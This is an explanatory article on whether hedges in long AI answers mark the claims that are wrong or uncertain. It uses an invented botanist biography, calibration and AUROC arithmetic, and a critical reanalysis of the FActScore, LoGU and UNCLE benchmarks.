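# Do hedges in long AI answers mark the claims that are uncertain?

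## What does it mean for a hedge to mark the uncertain claim?

A hedge is wording that signals doubt about a statement, such as "probably", "I think" or "I am not sure when". When a user asks a large language model for a biography or a report, the answer contains dozens of separate statements, and usually some are right and some are wrong. The model can easily produce hedges, but they may not fall on the statements that are in fact doubtful.

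In a short answer, a hedge can hardly mark the wrong claim. The question "When was Barack Obama born?" calls for one date, so a hedge anywhere in the reply can only apply to that date. A long answer has many places for a hedge, and most of them would be wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems of the time for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each state one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. A ChatGPT biography contained about eight sentences and 35 facts, and Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts on average. It supported 42% for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and 71% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering.

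*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of hedging in long answers, calls the same unit an atomic claim. A whole sentence would be too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A warning attached to a sentence would often have covered true statements along with false ones.

Min and colleagues also found that facts late in a biography were less accurate than early ones. They suggest that nationality and profession, which tend to come first, appear more often in the training text, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. Accuracy fell steeply for obscure people, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT. A writer who knew only these two patterns could place hedges better than at random.

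### One biography, written three ways

*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010), which describes a competition for programs that detect uncertain statements, traces the term "hedge" to the linguist George Lakoff in 1972. The usual cues are auxiliaries such as "may", verbs such as "suggest", adverbs such as "probably" and conjunctions such as "or". Each cue has a scope, the part of the text to which the doubt applies. One of the paper's examples comes from a medical report: "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis." The cue is "raises the question of", and its scope runs from there to the end of the sentence. The thickening is an observation and only the cystitis is doubtful, so a program that deletes everything within the scope still keeps a reliable fact.

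An invented biography of an invented botanist shows what scope does in a longer text.

> Marit Ellvand was a Norwegian botanist. She was born in Bergen in 1902 and studied in Copenhagen. She worked at the museum in Tromsø, where she catalogued Arctic mosses, and she led two expeditions to Svalbard. Her field guide appeared in 1951. She died in 1977.

The text makes ten atomic claims: her nationality, her profession, her birthplace, her year of birth, her studies, her post in Tromsø, her work on mosses, the two expeditions, the year of the field guide and the year of her death. Suppose three of them are wrong because she was actually born in 1905, the guide came out in 1954, and she never led an expedition. The wording doesn't distinguish these three claims from the other seven.

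The second version keeps every word and adds a sentence at the end: "Some of these details may be inaccurate, so please check them against a reliable source." This is a blanket caveat, a warning that covers a whole answer or passage without identifying the doubtful claims. The warning is true, but a reader who follows it has to look up all ten details.

The third version uses targeted hedges, each with a single claim as its scope.

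> Marit Ellvand was a Norwegian botanist. She was born in Bergen, I think in 1902, and probably studied in Copenhagen. She worked at the museum in Tromsø, where she catalogued Arctic mosses, and she led two expeditions to Svalbard. Her field guide appeared in 1951, though I am not sure of the year. She died in 1977.

Two of the three hedges are on wrong claims, the year of birth and the year of the guide. The third is on a correct claim, the one about Copenhagen. The claim about Svalbard is also wrong but has no hedge.

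Small changes in wording can change a hedge's scope. In "born in Bergen, I think in 1902", the doubt covers only the year. In "I think she was born in Bergen in 1902", it covers both the place and the year, and a reader cannot tell which is uncertain. Trained annotators have the same problem. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) describes a collection of biomedical texts with hedges and their scopes marked by hand. It discusses the phrase "mild viral or reactive airways disease", which could mean either that the disease is certainly mild and its cause is uncertain, or that it is mild only if it is viral. Context seldom settles such cases, and the annotators' rule was to mark the widest scope available.

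Even a hedge in the middle of a text can be too broad. Yang and colleagues accept a statement that the model does not know a person's birthday as a proper expression of uncertainty, but reject "I am not sure about [a person]'s early life". For Ellvand, "early life" could include the year of birth, the birthplace and the studies, so the sentence is a smaller blanket caveat. Unlike "I think in 1902", the accepted form also withholds the date. This avoids a possible error but loses the information whenever the model would have been right.

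### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the claims it presents as 70% certain are correct. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right claims from wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so they argue that uniform hedging carries no signal.

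Suppose the caveat on the Ellvand biography were as precise as possible and read "each statement here has a 70% chance of being right". Seven of the ten claims are right, so the caveat is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, or mean squared error, measures how far such confidences are from the truth. It counts a right claim as 1 and a wrong claim as 0, then averages the squared differences between these values and the stated confidences. Each right claim contributes (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each wrong claim 0.7² = 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

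In the version with targeted hedges, one of the three hedged claims is right, so the calibrated confidence for them is 1/3. Six of the seven unhedged claims are right, so the calibrated confidence for those is 6/7. The hedged claims contribute 2 × (1/3)² + (2/3)² ≈ 0.67 and the unhedged ones 6 × (1/7)² + (6/7)² ≈ 0.86, for a total of about 1.52 and an average of about 0.15 per claim.

Both versions are perfectly calibrated, so the whole improvement comes from splitting the claims into a group that is mostly wrong and a group that is mostly right. It equals the average squared difference between each group's rate and the overall rate of 0.7, weighted by group size: 0.3 × (1/3 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × (6/7 − 0.7)² ≈ 0.058, which is the difference between 0.21 and 0.152.

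Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right claim carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The biography has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. With the targeted hedges, 12 pairs are in the correct order, 8 are ties and 1 is reversed, so the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76. Under the blanket caveat, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

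Two simpler figures describe where the hedges fall. Hedge precision is the share of hedged claims that are doubtful, and hedge recall is the share of doubtful claims that carry a hedge. If "doubtful" means wrong, both are 2/3 in this example. Precision should be compared with the base rate, the share of all claims that are doubtful, which is 0.3. Three hedges placed at random on the ten claims would fall on 0.9 wrong claims on average, for an expected precision of 0.3.

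| Version of the biography | Confidence in each claim | Hedge precision | Hedge recall | AUROC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 1 for all | undefined | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Blanket caveat | 0.7 for all | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Three hedges, two of them on wrong claims | 1/3 if hedged, 6/7 if not | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Three hedges, all of them on right claims | 1/3 if hedged, 6/7 if not | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

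The last row gives a reason not to reward hedging regardless of placement, since three hedges in the wrong places leave a reader worse off than none. Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. The blanket caveat, counted as a hedge on every claim, has perfect recall even though it doesn't single out the errors. A single hedge on the year of birth would have perfect precision but miss two of the three errors.

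A precision figure also means little without the base rate. A precision of 0.6 would be twice the chance level for the Ellvand biography. But in the InstructGPT biographies that Min and colleagues examined, well over half of the facts were unsupported or irrelevant, so hedges placed at random would have reached nearly the same precision.

Real hedges rarely state a probability, so readers have to infer one. A reader might take "I think" to mean 60% and a flat statement to mean 95%. On that reading, the targeted version is no longer calibrated, because only one hedged claim in three is right. Its mean squared error rises to 0.18, which is still below the 0.21 of the perfectly calibrated caveat. The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the claims are ranked. A reader who learns that a model's "I think" usually means one chance in three can correct for it, but no such correction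 can identify the three wrong claims from a warning that applies equally to all ten.

### Error and the model's own confidence

So far, a claim has counted as doubtful if it is wrong. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, instead count a claim as doubtful if the model itself lacks confidence in it. They ask the model the same question many times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original claim. The fewer the contradictions, the higher the model's intrinsic confidence. An answer is faithful if each claim sounds as certain as the model's intrinsic confidence in it warrants. In their example, an answer says without a hedge that Obama is an American politician and adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". This answer is faithful if repeated answers agree on the profession and vary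 on the year.

Hedge precision and hedge recall for the Ellvand text depend on which of the two targets is used. Suppose that twenty repetitions give varying years for her birth and for the field guide, and that they name Copenhagen eleven times and Oslo nine times. All twenty agree on the two expeditions to Svalbard and on the remaining claims. The three hedges then fall on exactly the three claims on which the model's answers vary, so precision and recall are both 1 when measured against the model's own lack of confidence, though both are still 2/3 when measured against error.

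The Svalbard claim is the troublesome case because it is a confident mistake, and such mistakes are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 repeated it. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on short science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so.

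Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers vary in meaning, on four mid-sized models. It separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, around or below chance. Part of this drop follows from how the errors were selected, because a measure of variation cannot detect an error that never varies. The selection does not explain the growing share of such errors in larger models, which is the more worrying result, though these are open models from 2024 answering short questions.

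A model can be confidently wrong even on questions it is able to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of false answers to such questions had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had earlier put the share at 10% to 40%, with similar results for Gemma and Llama models. Both studies also found many correct answers with low certainty, like the Copenhagen claim.

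Yona, Aharoni and Geva give two reasons why hedges should follow the model's own confidence rather than the truth of its claims. The first is feasibility. A model can hedge according to truth only if it can tell which of its claims are true, and where it cannot, a demand for calibration pushes it towards hedging everything equally. The second is honesty. They imagine a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels and repeats it consistently. Hedging that falsehood would be good calibration, but it would misrepresent the model's internal state.

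For a reader, the argument from honesty is weaker than the argument from feasibility. Someone who wants to know whether Ellvand went to Svalbard is better served by a hedge on that sentence, however confident the model was when it wrote it. The argument from feasibility is harder to dismiss because a model can only act on signals it has. The model's confidence then serves as a stand-in for truth, and its accuracy as a stand-in has to be measured. *MetaFaith* (2025) accordingly separates the comparison of a model's wording with its intrinsic confidence from the comparison of that confidence with its accuracy.

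Yona, Geva and Matias accept that some errors will go unmarked if hedges follow the model's own confidence. They call errors like the Svalbard claim "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge can remove them. Without that knowledge, the model will still miss one error in three in the Ellvand biography, even if it words every claim exactly as confidently as its repeated answers warrant.

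## How do studies link hedges to doubtful claims?

The Ellvand biography is easy to score because its errors were invented along with the rest of it. For real answers, researchers have to find the errors themselves, and a useful study needs thousands of claims. They usually split each answer into atomic claims, label each claim as hedged or not and as doubtful or not, and cross-tabulate the results. Two studies from largely the same team apply this procedure directly to hedging. Yang and colleagues developed a version for LoGU, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, revised it for a benchmark with fixed questions. Both use GPT-4o for most of the judgements.

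### Splitting the answer

Most current work follows the method that Min and colleagues introduced with FActScore. A language model rewrites the answer as a list of short statements. A search then retrieves passages from Wikipedia or the web about each statement, and a model judges whether they support it. In LoGU, Yang and colleagues use this method to sort the unhedged claims into supported and refuted.

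*FactReasoner* (2025), a system for checking long answers, splits a paragraph into statements that must add nothing to it and must reuse its words where possible. They must also use names instead of pronouns so that each statement makes sense alone. In an example from *WildClaims* (2025), a study of factual claims in chatbot conversations, nobody can check "It was released in 2010" without knowing that "it" is the first iPad.

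Splitters differ in how finely they divide a text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several methods, including FActScore's, to two sentences by GPT-4. No method separated a date into day, month and year, or a place into city and state, and the automatic lists missed many claims found by splitting the text manually. The prompt also affects the results, so *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the same prompt to all four models it compares as splitters. Separate prompts had produced a gap of up to 0.14 on its Semantic-F1 score.

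How finely an answer is split into claims affects what a hedge seems to cover. If a splitter treats "born in Bergen, I think in 1902" as one claim about place and year, the hedge covers Bergen too. The biography then has nine claims instead of ten, and three are still wrong, so the base rate of wrong claims rises from 30% to 33% without any change in the text.

Some splitters also cap the number of claims they list. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) sets the cap at ten claims or four per sentence, whichever is smaller. A biography with 35 facts, the average for ChatGPT in 2023, would lose most of its claims and any hedges on them.

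Each question in UNCLE, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, names the aspects that the answer must cover. For example, a paragraph on the film *V for Vendetta* must include its duration, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Yang and colleagues chose this method over open-ended splitting because, they argue, different models cover different details of the same subject, often unimportant ones, so their hedges can't be compared fairly. The aspects come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and each has its own short question and reference answer. The benchmark has 3,932 long questions about 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Specifying the aspects makes models comparable, but it leaves out anything an answer adds beyond them, and few people ask for a biography by listing the facts they want.

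### Finding the hedge and its scope

Researchers then have to match hedges to claims. Computational linguists worked on this long before chatbots existed. Farkas and colleagues describe a competition with two tasks. In Task 1, programs had to find sentences containing uncertain information, either in biological papers or in Wikipedia articles. In Task 2, they had to identify the scope of each hedge, meaning the part of the sentence it applied to. According to the organisers' page, *CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, 23 teams took part. For Task 1, 22 submitted results for the biological papers and 16 for Wikipedia, but only 13 teams attempted Task 2.

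Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024) report in *You Should Probably Read This* that the winning program on the Wikipedia sentences reached an F1 score of 60.2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100. About 77% of the sentences were certain, so a program that flagged every sentence as uncertain would have had a precision of 23%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 37. The winning program used only the words in each sentence, not their order. Later neural networks reached 67.5, and Katerenchuk and Levitan reached 70.2. For the biomedical texts, they cite a best score of 86.2. They attribute the difference partly to "weasel words" in Wikipedia, such as "some believe", which present a claim without a source.

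Chen, Song and Heo (2017) report in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* that programs for the scope task classified each word of a sentence as inside or outside the scope. They also discuss a sentence from a medical abstract that would be hard even for a person to classify this way. The sentence contrasts the established role of a stomach bacterium in ulcers with "conflicting results" in patients with HIV, but does not make clear which proposition the results conflict about. A reader would need the surrounding text to find out.

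Studies now usually use a language model to find hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) has a model list the hedge phrases in a one-sentence answer, such as "I think" and "I could be mistaken", without the content around them. Leaving out the content is harmless if the sentence makes only one claim. For a biography, the same list would show how many hedges there were but not which claims they applied to.

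UNCLE starts from the claims. It gives GPT-4o the whole paragraph with the short questions and reference answers, and GPT-4o labels each aspect as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The label is "uncertain" if the statement about that aspect contains a hedge or expresses a lack of knowledge. GPT-4o has to work out which claims each hedge covers while reading, with no separate step for this. The label also ignores the strength of the hedge. "Almost certainly in 1902" and "I have no idea when" both count as uncertain, and UNCLE doesn't check whether the hedged date is right.

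### Deciding which claims are doubtful

A fact-checker can compare "I think she was born in 1902" with sources, but cannot check "I am not sure when she was born" because it gives no date. In LoGU, Yang and colleagues therefore turn each claim into a short question, such as "When was she born?", and put it to the same model. If the model answers wrongly, they regard the claim as truly uncertain and the hedge as justified.

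Checking claims against sources has other limits. It counts a correct year as sound even if the model gave several years about the same probability and picked the right one by luck. It also depends on what the source covers, and Wikipedia may not include a true detail about an obscure botanist.

The short question has a different weakness, because a single answer is partly a matter of chance. In UNCLE, Yang and colleagues ask each short question five times, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and call the fact unknown only if all five answers are wrong. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, independently each time, LoGU's test marks the fact as doubtful with probability 1 − *p*, and UNCLE's much stricter test does so with probability (1 − *p*)⁵.

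| Chance of a right answer | Doubtful after one question (LoGU) | Doubtful after five questions (UNCLE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 20% | less than 0.1% |

Hedge precision figures from LoGU and UNCLE are not comparable. A model that hedged only the facts it gets right 20% of the time would be hedging sensibly, but its hedge precision would be 80% on LoGU's test and 33% on UNCLE's.

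Neither test measures the model's own confidence. In the Ellvand example, the model named Copenhagen in eleven of twenty repetitions, so it has a 55% chance of answering correctly. All five answers would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so UNCLE would almost always class the fact as known and count the hedge as a mistake, even though the model's answers vary between two cities. By contrast, all five answers would repeat the false expeditions in the Svalbard claim, so UNCLE would class that fact as unknown and expect a hedge. "Unknown" in these studies means that the model fails to give the correct answer, so it includes the confident mistakes that Yona and colleagues would leave unhedged.

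The form of the question is also a problem in the Svalbard example. "How many expeditions did she lead to Svalbard?" presupposes that there were some, and a model can answer "Did she lead an expedition to Svalbard?" correctly half the time by guessing. UNCLE largely avoids this because its questions cover only properties that Wikidata lists for the subject. But Wikidata's answers can be incomplete. For the distribution format of *V for Vendetta*, the only reference answer is "video on demand", so a model that correctly answered "DVD" five times could still fail the test.

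Yang and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that other tests are possible. For UNCLE, they suggest using more samples, adding a middle category for facts that the model may know, and examining the model's internal states.

### From labels to scores

With both sets of labels, researchers can make a table that counts the correct, incorrect and hedged answers for known and unknown facts. The example below uses invented numbers for 100 aspects.

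| | Correct | Incorrect | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 60 | 9 | 6 | 75 |
| Unknown | 1 | 20 | 4 | 25 |
| Total | 61 | 29 | 10 | 100 |

The model gets one unknown fact right, which can happen when it guesses correctly in the paragraph after failing the short question five times. Yang and colleagues compute five scores from a table like this.

| Score | Formula | In the example |
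|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy (FA) | correct / (correct + incorrect) | 61/90 = 68% |
| Uncertain accuracy (UA), or hedge precision | hedged and unknown / hedged | 4/10 = 40% |
| Unknown-to-uncertain rate (UUR), or hedge recall | hedged and unknown / unknown | 4/25 = 16% |
| Known-to-correct rate (KCR) | correct and known / known | 60/75 = 80% |
| Expression accuracy (EA) | (correct and known + hedged and unknown) / all | 64/100 = 64% |

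A UA of 40% is 1.6 times the base rate of 25%, even though most of the hedges fall on known facts. Dividing recall by the share of aspects that carry a hedge gives the same ratio, 16% over 10%. But with only four hits in ten hedges, the 95% confidence interval for UA runs from about 12% to 74%, which includes the base rate. This matters for models that rarely hedge, because their UA may be based on only a few hedges.

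LoGU illustrates how UA can mislead without a base rate. When Yang and colleagues told Mistral 7B, a small open model, to express uncertainty, its UA was 77% on biographies and 30% on LongFact, a set of questions on many topics. Without that instruction, 61% of its claims in the biographies were wrong, against 14% in LongFact. These error rates are only a stand-in for the base rate, which is the share of short questions that the model would fail. On this rough comparison, UA is about 1.3 times the base rate for the biographies and 2.2 times for LongFact, so the model may have placed its hedges better in LongFact despite the lower UA.

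UNCLE does not list the base rate, but readers can calculate it from the other scores. EA is the average of KCR and UUR, weighted by the shares of known and unknown facts, so the unknown share is (KCR − EA) / (KCR − UUR). In the invented table, this is (80 − 64) / (80 − 16) = 25%. The published scores for GPT-3.5's long answers also give about 25%.

Hedging can lower EA even when the share of hedges that fall on unknown facts is above the base rate. A hedge on an unknown fact adds one to the numerator, while a hedge on a known fact subtracts one if the model would otherwise have stated it correctly. If the model in the example had not hedged and had stated the six hedged known facts correctly, its EA would have been 66%, two points higher than with the hedges, even though the hedges were better than random. Under these conditions, hedging raises EA only if more than half of the hedges fall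 on unknown facts.

FA can rise without any improvement in hedging because its formula excludes hedged claims. If the model in the example dropped 15 of its 20 wrong statements about unknown facts and kept its ten hedges as they were, FA would rise from 68% to 61/75, or 81%.

LoGU shows a similar pattern. After training on answers with added hedges, Mistral 7B made 6.5 wrong claims per biography instead of 27.9, and its FA rose from 39% to 65%. But it hedged only 6.3 claims per biography, so at least 15 of the 21 errors that disappeared were not turned into hedges. If training had turned 6.3 wrong claims into hedges and changed nothing else, FA would have risen only to 45%. The biographies also became shorter and lost about five correct claims each. Readers benefit from fewer errors, but the higher FA is weak evidence that the model has learned where to hedge, and LoGU does not report recall.

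UNCLE's judge counts a missing aspect as incorrect, so models cannot gain by omitting it. A model that leaves out a birth date therefore gets the same mark as one that invents a date, even though the invented date is worse for a reader.

### Where the labels go wrong

Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove a hedge before anyone looks for it. "She probably studied in Copenhagen" easily becomes "Ellvand studied in Copenhagen", which then counts as a confident claim. Chen and colleagues cite a 2001 finding that scientists, too, often omit the original hedges when they paraphrase one another's claims. Chen and colleagues also describe a database that can't record doubt because it stores medical findings only as a subject, a verb and an object, for example "HIV causes AIDS".

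Extractors treat hedged statements differently. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires every atomic claim to be a fact worth verifying, which seems to rule out "I am not sure when she was born". *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking clinical text against health records, also accepts hypotheses as claims, such as a suspected diagnosis. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, each claim must keep its material qualifiers but also point to the smallest stretch of the answer that states it. In "Her field guide appeared in 1951, though I am not sure of the year", that stretch could end at the comma and leave out the hedge.

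Several recent systems try to preserve the wording. *Decomposed Entailment*, the system with the ten-claim limit, tells the model to copy claims exactly. This would keep "probably" but could still lose a hedge in the next sentence. *TriQua* (2026) adds a check after splitting, in which a judge must reject any extracted fact that has dropped "might", "could", "probably" or "likely". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents a splitter that puts implied context in square brackets, which could also hold a hedge from another sentence. Rules in a prompt may not be enough, because *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* suggests that the worked examples in a prompt influence the splitting more than the instruction does. The prompt therefore probably needs examples that contain hedges.

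An automatic comparison of the claim with the original may also miss the loss of a hedge. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of how hearsay turns into stored fact when an AI system condenses its memories, compared statements using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The flat statement "Alice is an admin" had a similarity of 0.90 to an equally confident paraphrase and 0.91 to a version with "probably". A similarity check that accepts the paraphrase would therefore also accept the hedged version. A simple classifier still separated hedged from confident versions perfectly, so the embeddings did contain the difference.

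Sometimes splitting an answer into claims keeps a hedge but separates it from the claim it qualifies. In one of LoGU's sample answers, about a king from George R. R. Martin's novels, the trained model states that he was born in 27 BC, "though I am not sure when exactly this event occurred". A splitter could list the year as one claim and the uncertainty about it as another. The year would then count towards FA as a confident, correct statement, and the hedge would count separately towards UA.

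These procedures handle blanket caveats poorly. *AgenticFinBench* excludes disclaimers, predictions and opinions from the list of claims. The warning at the end of the second Ellvand biography would therefore attach to no claim, and the text would have a recall of 0 instead of 1, like the version without hedges. *TriQua* could err in the other direction. Its judge must fail a fact if a hedge anywhere in the text undermines it, so one caveat would fail all ten claims if the rule were read literally.

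LoGU uses GPT-4o to filter out vaguer hedges inside the text, such as a remark about someone's "early life", but it doesn't make clear whether these hedges count as failures or are left out of the calculation. Suppose a model produces four specific hedges on unknown facts, two specific hedges on known facts and four vague ones. Its UA is 40% if the vague hedges count as failures and 67% if they are left out. The filter also seems to miss some vague hedges. In the paper's breakdown, they made up much of the "true uncertainty" that prompted models expressed, including a sentence about a person's early life.

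The judge also makes mistakes. For UNCLE, two annotators checked 100 random samples and found an error rate of 5% in the labels for long answers and 3% for short ones. GPT-4o sometimes accepted partly correct lists that also contained false items, and long numbers that were only close to the right value. Both mistakes make a model look more accurate than it is. For LoGU, Yang and colleagues had people rate the helpfulness and fluency of the answers, but they report no comparable check of the labels.

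A 5% error rate is low for judging facts, but it may be too high for counting rare hedges. UNCLE's scores imply that GPT-3.5 hedged only about 1.6% of the aspects in its long answers. At that rate, 100 samples would contain one or two hedges, too few to show how reliably GPT-4o recognises them. If GPT-4o mistook just 1% of the unhedged statements for hedged ones, more than a third of the hedges it counted would be false.

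UNCLE's published scores are also inconsistent. Facts are classed as unknown based on the same five short answers, so a model's base rate of unknown facts should be identical for its long and short answers. For GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, the two rates agree to within a fraction of a point. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the scores imply a rate of 25% for long answers and 13% for short ones. DeepSeek's rates are 26% and 20%. These gaps are too large to be due to rounding, so even the chance level of hedge precision is uncertain for these two models.

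## Do models hedge the facts they do not know?

Models mostly don't hedge the facts they do not know, even when the prompt tells them to. Yang and colleagues used UNCLE to test ten language models from 2023 and 2024, and told each to "express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about". In their long answers, the models hedged only 0.8% to 6% of the facts they did not know, and their hedge precision ranged from 8% to 58%.

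These scores come from the May 2025 version. In the final version, presented at the EMNLP conference that November, Yang and colleagues also conclude that current models fail to convey uncertainty appropriately in long answers.

### What the models had to write

Yang and colleagues wanted both well-documented and obscure subjects for UNCLE, so they used the number of properties Wikidata lists for a subject as a rough measure of how much the web contains about it. For each of the five domains, they kept the most common properties, then removed by hand those that made poor questions, such as a film's IMDb number.

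| Domain | Subjects | Long questions | Some of the required aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 319 | 1,275 | date and place of birth, citizenship, languages |
| Companies | 264 | 896 | date of establishment, founders, chief executive |
| Films | 236 | 754 | genre, director, release date, duration |
| Astronomical objects | 171 | 642 | mass, radius, orbital period, density |
| Diseases | 76 | 365 | date of discovery, symptoms, diagnosis, treatments |

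Most subjects appear in several long questions about different aspects. There are more than 20,000 matching short questions, about five for every long question. For Pluto, a model writes one paragraph that covers the mass, radius, orbital period and density, and separately answers "What is Pluto's mass?" and a short question about each of the other facts. Comparing the answers shows whether a model that hedges a fact when asked about it alone also hedges it in a paragraph.

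UNCLE classifies four of the models as closed: the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-Chat. The six open models are a small and a large version each of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2. UNCLE has no scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, so its results may not apply to them.

### How many unknown facts carry a hedge

The published scores don't include the share of facts that each model did not know or the share of aspects that it hedged, but simple arithmetic gives both. The formula in the previous section gives the unknown share. Multiplying that share by recall gives the share of all aspects that are both unknown and hedged, and dividing that by precision gives the share of all aspects that are hedged. The table shows the results for long answers.

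| Model | Unknown facts (calculated) | Aspects hedged (calculated) | Hedge recall (UUR) | Hedge precision (UA) | Precision divided by unknown share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24.6% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 32.3% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.3% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 13.8% | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 25.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 41.2% | 1.1 |
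| Llama 3 70B | 23.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 40.0% | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.7% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 46.7% | 1.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 37.2% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 50.7% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 57.8% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 31.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 44.3% | 1.4 |

For Llama 3 70B, the scores are enough to reconstruct what happened to an average set of 1,000 aspects.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Hedged | Total |
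|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 656 | 109 | 3 | 768 |
| Unknown | 43 | 187 | 2 | 232 |
| Total | 699 | 296 | 5 | 1,000 |

These paragraphs contain five hedges, and 296 statements are wrong or missing. Only two of the hedges concern facts the model did not know. Hedging all 232 unknown facts would still leave 109 mistakes unmarked, because they concern facts that Llama 3 70B got right at least once when asked about them separately.

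The models may have been confident about some of the 187 unhedged mistakes, as with the Svalbard expeditions. UNCLE does not record whether the five wrong answers agreed with one another, so low recall could mean either that the models had no doubt about most of these facts or that they had doubts and left them out of the paragraph.

The larger version of each open model knew more facts than the smaller one, but hedged a smaller share of the facts it did not know. This share, the recall, fell from 1.1% to 0.8% for Llama 3, from 2.2% to 1.9% for Mistral and from 4.0% to 2.8% for Qwen2. The ratio of precision to the unknown share rose in all three families, so the larger models placed their hedges somewhat better, but they used them even less often. Three pairs of models are too few to predict what still larger ones would do.

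### Are the hedges better placed than chance?

If a model hedged at random, the share of its hedges that fell on unknown facts would match the share of all facts that were unknown. GPT-4, which had the highest recall of the ten models, hedged about 66 of every 1,000 aspects. About 9 of those hedges fell on unknown facts, and random placement would have put about 10 there. On the published scores, GPT-4 placed its hedges no better than chance.

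Llama 3 70B did better, with a precision of 40% against a base rate of 23%. It hedged only about 90 times in the whole benchmark, assuming 20,000 aspects, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 30% to 50%, which is still above the base rate. For Llama 3 8B, the interval is about 35% to 48%, which includes the base rate of 38%. Qwen2 7B has the highest precision in the table, but random hedges would have reached 51% because it did not know about half of the facts. These intervals treat each hedge as independent, but hedges probably cluster in answers about the same obscure subjects, which would make the intervals wider.

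The previous section's comparison of long and short answers also provides a check on this arithmetic. The unknown shares from the two kinds of answer agree to within 0.2 percentage points for six of the ten models and differ by a little over one point for GPT-3.5 and Qwen2 7B. The gaps for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek are large, which makes their ratios unreliable. Using the unknown share from short answers, Claude's ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.3, still below chance, and DeepSeek's would be 1.4 instead of 1.1.

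GPT-4's scores have a different problem, which is that they contradict each other. Its expression accuracy implies that known facts it stated correctly make up 73.9% of all aspects. But it stated only 93.4% of the aspects without a hedge, and its factual accuracy implies that 76.9% of those were right, or 71.8% of all aspects. The known facts it got right can't outnumber all the facts it got right. If the factual accuracy is the reliable figure, hedges covered at most 3.9% of the aspects and their precision was at least 23%, well above chance. The scores may conflict because some are averages over answers while others pool all the aspects.

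All six open models pass this check in both formats. The long answers of the other three closed models also pass, but the short answers of all four closed models fail. The chance-level result for GPT-4 is therefore provisional, and the evidence from the open models is firmer. Their hedges do 1.1 to 1.7 times as well as random placement.

Hedges may still reflect a model's doubts when the factor is near 1, because UNCLE counts a fact as unknown only if the model gets it wrong every time. Many facts that the model is unsure of therefore count as known. A model that hedged exactly the facts it gets right one time in three would have a precision of only 13%, about the same as GPT-4's. This does not explain low recall, which is measured only on the facts that count as unknown.

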